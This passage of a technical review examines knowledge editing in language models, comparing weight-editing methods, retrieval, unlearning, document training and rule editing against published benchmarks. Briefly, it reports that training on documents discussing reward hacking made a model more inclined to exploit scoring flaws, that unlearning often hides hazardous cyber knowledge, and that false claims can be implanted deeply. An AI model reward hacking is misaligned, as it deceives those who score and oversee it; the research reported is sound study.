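| One edit is small enough for a linear approximation. | Assumed | It is plausible for most layers of the Llama models, less so for T5-3B. |
| The principal directions stay fixed during further edits. | Assumed | The strongest directions hold up for a while, but the weak ones do not. |
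| Equal shifts cause a larger relative change in weaker directions. | Proved | It follows directly from the definition of $R_k$. |
| $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits. | Derived for the worst case | All shifts must point the same way. |
| A large $R_k$ makes the model perform worse. | Not proved | The correlation is strong for ROME and MEMIT but not for AlphaEdit. |

The proof covers the least controversial step, but the argument depends on the last one. A huge relative change may not matter to the later layers. After a single MEMIT edit in layer 30, the largest value of $R_k$ was 820,000, but this corresponds to a shift of only about 0.1, while the layer's output typically varies by about 16 along its strongest direction. The direction with the largest $R_k$ also accounts for nearly all of the average $R_k$ of 201 across the layer's 4,096 directions. Ren and colleagues write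 that the theorem concerns relative fragility and does not show that the weak directions carry meaning.

After a single edit, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all shifted the output of layer 30 by an average of 9.00, and they agreed almost as closely in layers 10 to 25. The three methods compute different updates, so one would expect larger differences between them if the edits caused these shifts. These measurements are therefore weak evidence for the theory.

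After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes in layer 30 were again in the directions with small singular values. Across different numbers of edits, the correlation between the typical $R_k$ and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20, which could easily be chance. Even the strong correlations do not establish the cause, because $R_k$ and the damage both increase with the number of edits and would be correlated even if something else about repeated editing caused the damage. Ren and colleagues seem right to call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory.

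### Reliability after 1,000 edits

The evidence for the decline does not depend on the theory. Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts from ZsRE, a question-answering collection, and left every edit in place. The model then answered freely, and another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. Its judgments matched human ones in 96 percent of 250 cases. The table shows how many of the edited questions the model answered with the new fact. The last column covers the full set of somewhat more than 1,000 edits.

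| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MEMIT's result is the most troubling for anyone who maintains a model, because an editor could not have predicted its collapse from earlier scores. At 500 edits, its reliability was only eight points below its starting value, and its score on rephrased questions had risen from 48 to 58 percent. By 1,000 edits, the model answered none of the questions correctly. AlphaEdit declined gradually and was still usable at the end, so collapse is not inevitable at this scale. But AlphaEdit reached only 28 percent on Llama-2-13B after the full set, and Ren and colleagues could not get it to work on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

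The paper also tested whether a model that reasons in steps keeps this ability after editing, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and five mathematics benchmarks. Before any edits, the model's average score was 53.5 percent. With ROME, it was 50.7 percent after ten edits and zero after a hundred. MEND reduced it to zero within ten edits. With AlphaEdit, it was still 53.1 percent after a hundred. The AlphaEdit results in mathematics therefore do not fit the paper's general claim that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities.

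The edits worked less well on this model, where AlphaEdit's reliability after sequential editing was 46 percent, compared with 69 percent on the ordinary Llama model. Ren and colleagues found cases in which the edited model produced the right next token, then returned to the outdated fact as it continued reasoning. In others it invented plausible explanations to keep its reasoning consistent. A model that generates a long chain of reasoning has many more chances to draw on knowledge the edit did not change.

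### A retrieval baseline

The same study compares these methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple form of retrieval that leaves the weights alone. These are the scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full sequence of ZsRE edits:

| | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
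| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The unedited model's locality score of 14.3 percent indicates that the column counts correct answers to unrelated questions, most of which the model could not answer even before editing. If the column compared answers with those given before the edit, the unedited model would score 100 percent. AlphaEdit's 8.4 percent therefore means a net loss of about two-fifths of the correct answers, not a change in 92 percent of all answers.

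SCR's largest lead over weight editing is in portability. A model can combine a new fact with what it learned in training when the fact is in the text it is given, but mostly fails when the fact has been edited into its weights. SCR also had the best average score in every comparison with weight editing in the study, including on two models with 13 and 14 billion weights.

SCR did not score best on every measure. After a single edit to Qwen3-14B, ROME's reliability was 68.5 percent and SCR's was 49.3. On a set of counterfactual edits to Llama-2-7B, SCR's score on unrelated questions was 11.6 percent, down from 29.7 for the unedited model, so retrieved text can also worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions. SCR takes longer to answer each question, although it adds facts faster. Three of the study's five authors had developed SCR, so an independent comparison would be useful.

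The test on events was less fair. Each event was described in a sentence or two, covering, for example, the founding of a company and the appointment of its chief executive. SCR received the original text, while the weight editors received triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it. After sequential editing of Llama-3.1, SCR answered 53 percent of the questions about events correctly and AlphaEdit 14 percent. Some of that gap may come from information missing from the triples.

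Thede and colleagues built a larger and more realistic test, WikiBigEdit (2025), from changes people had made to Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs, several hundred times as many as the ZsRE sequence. Specialized editing methods performed poorly at this scale. Retrieval did better, as did ordinary continued training of a small set of added weights. This result from a separate group makes it less likely that retrieval's advantage came only from the choice of SCR.

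### Sparse targets

Researchers continue to improve weight editing, and some recent methods do much better than MEMIT on large batches. AlphaEdit limits which inputs an update affects. Chen and colleagues work on the residual $r$ instead. If two edits have the updates $\Delta_a = r_a v_a^\top$ and $\Delta_b = r_b v_b^\top$, their overlap in the weights is

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b \rangle = (r_a \cdot r_b)(v_a \cdot v_b)$$

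The overlap is zero if the residuals are at right angles, whatever the inputs are. A program can't easily arrange this for thousands of facts, because it searches for each target separately and does not have the other residuals at hand. Chen and colleagues therefore make each residual sparse, so that any two are less likely to use the same dimensions. Their method, sparse target optimization (STO), adds one term to MEMIT's search for the target value $m$:

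$$\lambda_1 \|m - Wk\|_1$$

This term, the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries, pushes small entries toward zero and leaves the large ones almost untouched. Across 500,000 pairs of edits, the average overlap between residuals fell from 541 to 251, while the targets led to the new answers almost as reliably as before.

Two edits can still interfere when their residuals are at right angles. If Northtown's edit moves the output along one axis and Southtown's along another, the changes can't cancel or reinforce each other. But if the towns' keys are similar, part of Southtown's change still reaches Northtown and adds an unwanted component to its value. Sparsity can at best reduce the harm, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

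The table shows the results of 2,000 ZsRE edits made to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one batch. The first two columns count exact answers that the model generated freely. The last column gives the share of unrelated prompts for which the most probable next token stayed the same.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 79.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.8% | 72.8% | 33.0% |
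| STO | 88.9% | 82.6% | 63.8% |

This is a clear improvement, especially for unrelated prompts. On a second set of edits, based on CounterFact, STO answered 99.9 percent of the edited prompts exactly. It also combines well with other methods, and adding it to AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL raised the share of exact answers on that set from 86.8 to 99.2 percent. With 5,000 and 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, STO's lead over MEMIT was even larger.

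Even so, the most probable token changed for more than a third of the unrelated prompts in the table. A programmer who updated 2,000 entries in a database would not accept that a third of the other queries might return different results. Some of the changes may be harmless, such as a switch from "the" to "a", but the measure does not distinguish them from errors.

The edits were also made in a single batch, so the test does not measure the effect of adding more week after week. An editor could avoid successive edits by keeping the original weights and a list of all current facts, then applying the whole list to those weights after every change. That would work as long as one batch can hold all the facts. But the editor would then be maintaining an explicit list of facts outside the model anyway, and the edited weights would be a less exact copy of it.

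### Invented package names

Editing can also target a tendency instead of a list of facts. Language models that write software sometimes recommend packages, ready-made pieces of code, that do not exist. An attacker can register a malicious package under such a name and wait for someone to install it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents BOUND, an editing method designed to make models recommend nonexistent packages less often.

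Many packages may suit a task, so there is no single right answer to write into the weights. BOUND starts from prompts that often lead the model to invent package names. It looks for the five weight matrices that most affect whether the model favors invented names over real ones, and trains a small addition to each. The training rewards real names, penalizes invented ones and discourages other changes in the model's predictions. All three parts matter, and without the reward for real names, one of the three models tested stopped recommending real packages altogether.

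On average across these models, the share of invented names among all recommended packages fell from 44.6 to 9.0 percent on the 50 prompts used for each edit, and from 44.2 to 15.3 percent on other prompts. The share of answers with at least one real package rose from 80 to 85 percent on the prompts used for the edits. The additions take up 731 kilobytes, and scores on a standard programming test changed by less than two percentage points in most cases.

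ROME and MEMIT did poorly at this task. On Llama-3.1, ROME reduced the number of answers with invented package names, but it also reduced the share of answers containing any real package from 81.5 percent to 1.1 percent. MEMIT changed the model's behavior very little. Both methods need a clear subject and a fixed answer, which a request for suitable packages doesn't have.

BOUND shows that an edit can usefully spread beyond the examples it was trained on when spreading is the aim. Each run trained one joint change on 50 prompts, so the results are not evidence that thousands of separate edits can coexist. The change carried over only weakly to code generation, where the share of invented packages fell by a relative 12.8 percent. On new requests for package recommendations, 31 percent of answers still contained at least one invented name. To count these names, Liu and colleagues had to check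 every recommendation against the public package index, including whether each package had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff.

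## Whether the consequences of an edited fact follow

After the edit, the model names Omar Reyes as mayor of Northtown. Its users will also ask who chairs the council, which town Reyes leads and what Lena Ortiz does now. In an expert system, the inference engine would apply a rule to work out who chairs the council, and truth maintenance would withdraw every conclusion that depended on Ortiz being mayor. A language model doesn't record which answers depend on others, so if the edit changes these related answers, it must do so in some other way.

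### A changed answer and a changed belief

A resident who believes that Reyes is mayor writes to him about the potholes, expects him to chair council meetings and stops sending Ortiz documents to sign. A pupil who has only memorized the new name for a quiz may do none of this. When researchers say that a language model believes something, they usually mean something like what the resident does: the model uses the information wherever it matters, whether or not it experiences anything. One changed answer is weak evidence of a changed belief in this sense.

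ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* goes further and claims that a fact in a neural network "is not stored; it is enacted", because many different computations end in the same answer. An edit that redirects one group of similar questions would then leave other routes to the old answer open. The essay offers no experiments, but the construction of ROME leads one to expect the same thing. ROME writes a new value for the key at "Northtown", and some questions never use that key:

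| Question | Name that supplies the key | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Northtown's mayor? | Northtown | The new value favors "Omar Reyes". |
| Which town does Omar Reyes lead? | Omar Reyes | None, unless his key resembles Northtown's. |
| What does Lena Ortiz do now? | Lena Ortiz | None, unless her key resembles Northtown's. |
| Who chairs Northtown's council? | Northtown | The new value may favor "Omar Reyes" here too. |

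After an edit that makes Reyes the mayor of Northtown, the model may correctly name him as chair of the council without connecting the chair with the mayor. The edited layer adds the same value at "Northtown" whatever the question is, so the model may also name Reyes as the founder of the local brewery. A tester could check for this by editing the mayor of a town whose councillors elect their own chair. If the model then names the new mayor as chair, the name has spread to a question that the edit should not affect.

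### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen, Biran and colleagues designed RippleEdits, a collection of about 5,000 edits, to measure such consequences. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for instance, the model should also give Lily-Rose Depp as his sibling. The collection has six kinds of test, shown here with questions about Northtown:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which town does Omar Reyes lead? |
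| A further step from the new object | Which party does Northtown's mayor belong to? |
| A step that leads to the edited subject | Who is mayor of the town where the glassworks stands? |
| Another name for the subject | Who is mayor of the Glass City? (a nickname for Northtown) |
| Preservation | If an edit adds one councillor, are the others still on the council? |
| Other relations | On which river does Northtown lie? |

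None of the weight-editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested changed the model's answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

MQuAKE, a test set that Zhong, Wu and colleagues published in 2023, focuses on questions that depend on chains of facts. For example, after an edit changes who a model names as the British prime minister, a question may ask for the prime minister's spouse. Models that reproduced the edited facts accurately still failed on most of the chained questions.

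The results of Ren and colleagues suggest that the models fail only partly because they lack the other facts in the chain. When retrieval supplied the new facts, the model's score on dependent questions was 55 percent of its score on questions about the edited facts, compared with 12 percent with AlphaEdit.

The order of the layers is a plausible reason. To name the party of Northtown's mayor in one pass, a model must first identify the mayor as Omar Reyes and then look up his party. Middle layers usually supply a subject's properties, but the computation has already passed many of those layers by the time attention carries the new name to the end of the prompt. If the prompt contains the name, the name goes through every layer.

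### Questions from mined rules

Building such tests takes work, because someone has to decide which questions depend on each edit. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automate the decision:

1. A program picks out the people, places and things in a set of editing questions and collects facts about them from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia.
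2. AMIE3, a program that mines rules, searches these facts for regularities.
3. A language model writes questions and answers based on the rules and facts.
4. The researchers edit a model and compare its answers with the expected ones.

One of their example rules is

$$\text{spouse}(X, Y) \wedge \text{citizenship}(X, Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y, Z)$$

They started from 831 questions in MLaKE, a multilingual editing test set, and 961 in MQuAKE, and edited three sizes of GPT-2. The main score is F1, which combines the share $P$ of the model's words that occur in the expected answer with the share $R$ of the expected words that the model gave:

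$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the expected answer is "Omar Reyes" and the model writes "Mayor Omar Reyes", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.8. These are scores on the MLaKE questions, as percentages:

| Method | Model | Edited facts | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ROME | GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 medium | 15.2 | 0.9 |
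| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

ROME and fine-tuning score lower on related facts than on edited facts, as expected if edits fail to carry over to their consequences. But the experiment reveals little about successful edits, because no combination of method and model gave the exact expected answer to more than 7.6 percent of the questions about edited facts.

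Moteu Ngoli and colleagues seem too generous in regarding the result for knowledge neurons as promising, because an edit that the model hardly ever reproduces can't have many consequences. The 14.3 percent more likely comes from questions that GPT-2 XL could answer without the edit. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, and the program derived it from a rule about database entries that share a thumbnail image.

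The rule about spouses has a different weakness, which is that spouses often share a citizenship but don't have to. In the paper's leading example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from the United Kingdom to Australia, and the model must also change her husband's nationality to pass the test. But Hobson's second husband, John Profumo, was a minister in the British government, so a model that kept him British would fail the test even though its answer would probably be correct.

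### One edit and several consistent worlds

Peter Hase, whose earlier work compared tracing with editing, argued in a 2024 paper with new co-authors that the right result of an edit is often undefined. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* lists twelve open problems and treats editing as a case of belief revision, which philosophers and logicians have studied for decades. The best-known theory of belief revision is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985.

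AGM describes an ideal reasoner who accepts a set of sentences $K$ and everything that follows from them. When the reasoner learns a new sentence $\varphi$, the result is a new set $K * \varphi$. Among other conditions, the new set must contain $\varphi$, and it must be free of contradictions unless $\varphi$ contradicts itself. If $\varphi$ is compatible with $K$, the reasoner gives up nothing. If they conflict, the reasoner first removes enough from $K$ that the negation of $\varphi$ no longer follows, and then adds $\varphi$:

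$$K * \varphi = \text{Cn}\big((K \div \neg\varphi) \cup \{\varphi\}\big)$$

The symbol $\div$ stands for the removal, and $\text{Cn}$ adds all the logical consequences.

Suppose the reasoner accepts three sentences about Northtown:

- $o$: Lena Ortiz is mayor.
- $u$: The town has at most one mayor.
- $r$: Every mayor chairs the council.

The new sentence $\varphi$ is that Omar Reyes is mayor. Since $o$ and $u$ together rule this out, the reasoner must drop one of them. Keeping $u$ and $r$ makes Reyes the only chair, while keeping $o$ and $r$ gives the council two chairs. Both results satisfy the conditions. AGM leaves the choice to a ranking of how firmly the reasoner holds each sentence, and logic alone does not supply the ranking.

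A person who knows about the election drops $o$ without hesitation. But the edit (Northtown, mayor, Lena Ortiz → Omar Reyes) contains no election, and it fits at least three accounts of what happened:

| What happened | Who chairs the council? | Who signed last year's budget? | What does Ortiz do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes won this year's election. | Reyes | Ortiz | Unknown |
| The old entry was an error, and Reyes was mayor all along. | Reyes | Reyes | Unknown |
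| The town now has two mayors. | Reyes and Ortiz | Ortiz | She is still a mayor. |

The first two accounts differ in whether the world changed or only the information about it did. A tester who expects the model to call Ortiz a former mayor is assuming that the world changed. Even on that assumption, the edit doesn't specify her current job, so the model's best answer to "What does Lena Ortiz do now?" may be that it doesn't know.

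Many connections between facts are also weaker than a rule. Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset from Wikidata in which a program can calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who follows the laws of probability, would conclude after an edit. Hobson's case shows why this is a better standard than a mined rule. Suppose that 90 percent of Australian women's husbands are Australian and the rest are British, and that ministers in London are a thousand times as common among British men as among Australian men. From the first figure alone, the odds that Hobson's husband is Australian are 9 to 1. The evidence that he was a minister in London outweighs this evidence about couples in general and lowers the odds to 9 to 1,000, a probability of just under 1 percent.

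Hase and colleagues are right that a model cannot be wrong about a consequence that nobody has defined, but many consequences hold on any sensible reading, so the failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE still count as failures. In all three accounts of Northtown, for example, Reyes leads the town and chairs its council, alone or with Ortiz. Testers could test only consequences like these. An editor could settle the others by also entering the date of the election and Ortiz's new job, but one change would then take several edits.

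### What remains of the old fact

A consequence may fail to follow because other parts of the network still encode the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the old fact after ROME and MEMIT edits, such as one that changes the element Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. A zero removes the weight at that position, and a one keeps it. The training rewarded masks that brought back the old answer, removed few weights and otherwise kept the model's predictions close to the original ones.

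They trained each mask on 3,000 edits covering ten relations and tested it on unseen edits from the same relations. For the masked models, the table gives the results on the unseen edits. The last two columns show how often the model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Edited model | Edited model with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
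| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen-2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% |

A mask that works on facts it was not trained on cannot have supplied those facts, so the information behind the old answers must have survived the edits. In 60 to 78 percent of these cases, the model's most probable next token was also the one it had produced before the edit. This fits earlier findings on self-repair and on how many layers can contribute to an answer.

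Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, editing raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, a 35-fold increase. Attention in later layers then gave most of its weight to this amplified signal, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. The average probability of the answer rose from 4.5 percent for the old fact to 87 percent for the new one. In this account, ROME leaves the old fact in the model and overrides it with a stronger signal.

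When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. The masked weights are therefore important to the method, although some edits succeeded without them. The results on LLaMA-3.2 are less striking, since the average probability of the answer rose from about 0.002 to 0.02 percent, which is hardly a dominant signal.

Holmov and colleagues believe that this suppression explains why edits do not propagate. It would explain why a model still calls Ortiz the mayor when asked about her by name. But their main experiments concern the edited facts, so the link to other questions is an interpretation. Suppression explains only part of the problem, because removing every trace of Ortiz's time as mayor would not teach the model that Reyes chairs the council.

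### Models that seem to have forgotten

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a body of material from a model, such as private data or instructions for cyberattacks, without replacing it or damaging the model's other abilities. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models after such training. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

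Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study in which Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could be useful in a cyberattack. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen toward chance, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

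Researchers found two ways in which accuracy can fall while the knowledge remains. With the methods that score best on the standard test, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times as strongly to text about cybersecurity as they did before, and the added noise disrupts how the model calculates the answer. With other methods, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. Infobae reports that these methods also damage the processing of unrelated text more.

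Researchers can also overestimate what survives. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so knowledge that seems to have survived may have come from the test. This objection does not apply to the figure of 14 models, because comparing probabilities does not change the weights. But a model without the knowledge could still rank some right answers first because they sound more plausible than the alternatives, so a model that had never learned the material would be a useful comparison.

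Infobae notes that the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that the results do not prove that complete removal is impossible, because they cover only particular models and methods.

*ShadowBench* (2026) tests a model on linked facts after the model has been trained to forget a named person or other subject. With well-known subjects, such as Elon Musk, the model often reconstructed the forbidden name in its written reasoning and used it to connect other facts, with leakage rates above 74 percent. With obscure subjects, it never produced the name but was still 60 to 90 percent accurate on the linked facts. Forgetting thus has the same difficulty as editing, because the training changes what the model does with a name but the associations around the name persist.

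### Training on many documents

A model originally learned about Northtown's mayor from many texts, if it learned about her at all. Document training imitates this. Another language model writes many documents in which the new fact is true, and a developer continues training the original model on them. One document might report the election, another might be the minutes of a council meeting with Reyes in the chair, and a third might be an interview with Ortiz about her new job. The consequences are then part of the training text, so the model does not have to derive them all from one changed fact. The documents also make clear which of the three accounts of Northtown is meant.

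In *Believe It or Not*, which appeared on Anthropic's research blog in 2025, Slocum and colleagues compared this approach with prompting and with direct editing of the weights. They measured what they call the depth of a belief in three ways:

- They asked questions several steps removed from the new fact, such as rough estimates of a quantity that depends on it.
- They challenged the model directly or had it examine its own answer critically, and checked whether it kept to the new fact.
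- They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to find out whether it represents the new fact in the same way as facts it learned in ordinary training.

Prompting and direct editing did not implant facts deeply by these measures. Document training often did, and the implanted facts behaved much like genuine knowledge. Document training was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. Models abandoned those claims more easily when challenged, and the classifiers could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. Anthropic summarizes the method as working "sometimes—but not always".

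The result for prompting differs from that in RippleEdits, where prompting did best, probably because the tests differ. RippleEdits tests whether the model can use a new fact, which is easy when the fact is stated in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues also test whether the model keeps asserting the fact when someone disputes it, and a model may well stop asserting a fact that appears only in one sentence of its prompt and contradicts what it learned in training.

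Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a related method, Synapse, in 2026. To test it, they built ParallelEvents, a set of 41 fictional scenarios that take place between 2030 and 2035. According to Inc. Russia, the scenarios include elections, sports tournaments, natural disasters and economic crises, with more than 24,000 entities and thousands of connected facts. In one, Brazil wins the 2034 World Cup, and in another, a typhoon hits Japan in 2032. Because the events are invented, a model can't have learned the answers earlier.

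Synapse uses a second language model to write news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers about these events. The training also teaches the model to decline a question when it has too little reliable information, which would suit the question about Ortiz's present job. Inc. Russia gives these results:

| Model | Synapse | A leading alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 73.67% | 63.32% |
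| Gemma 3 | 79.07% | 53.73% |

The advantage was greatest on questions that require connecting several events and working out their effects. This is better evidence for document training than a high score on single facts would be. The training material includes questions as well as articles, so some of the gain may come from practice with the test format. The trained models were sometimes less accurate on exact figures, such as the wind speed of a hurricane, and looking these up in an external database worked better. The researchers also haven't tested Synapse as a system that keeps a model up to date with real news.

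Document training seems to meet the condition about consequences more fully than ROME does, but it gives the editor less control. A developer can read the documents but cannot tell from them what the weights will contain after training. The effects may also go beyond facts. Another study on Anthropic's blog found that training a model on documents that discussed reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, made the model more inclined to do it, even though the documents contained no demonstrations. Similarly, minutes that show Reyes running rude and chaotic meetings might affect more than the model's answers about Northtown.

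None of these methods depends on the new fact being true. The edits in CounterFact are false, and everything in ParallelEvents is fiction. If Ortiz had won the election, a developer could still train the model on documents in which she lost. A shallow edit would leave contradictions that a careful user might notice, such as an answer that still describes Ortiz as mayor. After successful document training, the model would name Reyes as chair, say that Ortiz had a new job and keep to its answers when a user objected. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge, but a false claim about who is mayor of a small town contradicts very little that a model has learned.

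## Whether a general rule can be written into a trained model

When a rule changes, it would be much better to enter the new rule once than to edit every fact that depends on it. Suppose a new law makes the deputy mayor, instead of the mayor, the chair of every town council. In an expert system, an editor would only have to replace one rule. An editor who can only write facts into a language model would need a separate edit for every town, and MEMIT's collapse within 1,000 edits shows that this approach can fail.

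Successfully writing a general rule into a language model can mean three things. The model can state the rule, answering "the deputy mayor" when asked "Who chairs a town council?" It can apply the rule to a town that the editor never mentioned. Or it never breaks the rule, whoever asks and however they ask. Adding a single rule to an inference engine achieves all three, as long as no other rule interferes. A language model can do one without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

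### One rule in three forms

The altered geometric mean mentioned earlier, $\sqrt{a + b}$ instead of $\sqrt{a \times b}$, comes from RuleEdit-200, a test set by Wang and colleagues. It extends RuleEdit, a set of 80 rules, mostly from geometry, that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026. RuleEdit-200 has 200 rules from mathematics and introductory physics, each with a formula, a description and a worked example. Google's language model Gemini wrote the altered versions of the rules, and a person checked them.

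Two of the measures are specific to rules. Rule understanding tests whether the model has adopted the new rule consistently in all three forms, and instance portability tests whether it applies the rule to given numbers. The edited models gave free-form answers, which another language model judged.

Wang and colleagues also propose an editing method, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), which builds on MEMIT. It makes one joint change to early layers for the formula and the description, and a separate change to middle layers for the worked example. The table compares DMLE with MEMIT and with putting the new rule in the prompt. Prompting does not change the weights, so it has no locality score.

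| Model | Method | Reliability | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 88.88% | 44.75% | 23.08% | 11.25% |
| GPT-J | Rule in the prompt | 67.00% | – | 30.92% | 18.88% |
| GPT-J | DMLE | 95.00% | 46.79% | 59.19% | 84.92% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MEMIT | 53.50% | 23.00% | 26.58% | 12.38% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Rule in the prompt | 95.17% | – | 38.58% | 28.00% |
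| LLaMA-3-8B | DMLE | 54.16% | 34.38% | 41.21% | 45.88% |

A model can learn an edited answer without learning the rule behind it. After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 89 percent of the edited prompts but scored only 11 percent on rule understanding. DMLE did far better on GPT-J and slightly better still on two Qwen models, but on LLaMA-3-8B it failed on nearly half of the edited prompts themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because DMLE depends on MEMIT, which also does poorly on that model.

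Locality was low everywhere. Even on the best model, DMLE scored 52 percent on questions that the edit should not have affected. In one example, the edited GPT-J was given a prompt for the formula of the arithmetic mean and continued with "The geometric mean of a and b is".

### Three entries and two groups of layers

DMLE has a large lead in rule understanding because the editor enters the formula, the description and the worked example of each rule. The older methods edited each of these forms separately, so a model that had apparently received only the formula had to produce the other two by itself. The older methods' scores are averages over the three forms.

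An experiment on Qwen2-7B allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. The first row below comes from the main comparison, and the other rows come from a test of DMLE's parts:

| Edit | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.92% | 19.63% |
| All three forms in the same layers | 50.58% | 82.50% |
| All three forms, with the example in middle layers | 63.92% | 84.88% |
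| DMLE, which also joins the formula and the description | 64.58% | 87.63% |

DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT in rule understanding. Entering all three forms of the rule in MEMIT's default layers accounts for 63 of those points, and the choice of layers adds little more than two. The choice of layers matters more for applying the rule to numbers, where it accounts for 13 of the 25 points gained. On LLaMA-3-8B, it adds about five points to instance portability and two to rule understanding.

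Wang and colleagues chose the layers by causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted computation to see which ones bring the answer back. In GPT-J, the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. The other three models showed a similar separation. The researchers ran 1,000 traces per form but used only 200 different prompts, five times each.

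They interpret the peaks as places where the model stores different forms of a rule. But a worked example also requires arithmetic, so the later peak may instead show where the model calculates. The gain on examples is still interesting because Hase and colleagues had found that tracing hardly helps to choose which layer to edit to change a fact. However, the experiment compares the traced layers with only one other range, so it doesn't establish that those layers are the best ones.

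### New numbers with the same answer

Testing whether a model has learned a rule requires numbers that did not occur in the edit. In the published example, the edit uses 16 and 9, and the test uses 12 and 13. Both pairs give 5 under the altered rule, so a model that had only memorized the answer would pass. GPT-J wrote out the intermediate steps, $\sqrt{12 + 13} = \sqrt{25} = 5$, which suggests that it used the formula. The numbers 20 and 16 would have made a better test because the correct answer would be 6.

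The example for rule understanding is weaker. Its test prompt, "The geometric mean of two numbers can be described as", is identical to the prompt the editor used to enter the description. This is a real test for a model that has received only the formula, but it repeats an edited prompt for a model edited with DMLE. If the other rules follow the same pattern, part of DMLE's high score shows only that a model can hold several entries about one rule at once, which is useful but much less than understanding the rule.

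A second case concerns the law of refraction, which says how light bends when it passes from one material into another. The edit replaces the multiplication in $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$ with subtraction:

$$n_1 - \sin\theta_1 = n_2 - \sin\theta_2$$

With $n_1 = 1.5$, $\sin\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $n_2 = 1.2$, the true law gives 0.625 for $\sin\theta_2$, and the altered one gives 0.2. The edited GPT-J correctly applied the altered law and answered 0.2, but it could not state the formula reliably. When the tester asked for it in slightly different words, the model gave a jumble of sums and products that matched neither version.

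Neither case tests what else in mathematics would have to change. Under the altered rule, the geometric mean of 1 and 1 is about 1.41, which is larger than their arithmetic mean of 1, so the theorem that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean would be false. A false rule like this has no obvious set of correct consequences, for the same reason that a false fact often has none.

### Rules about law and medicine

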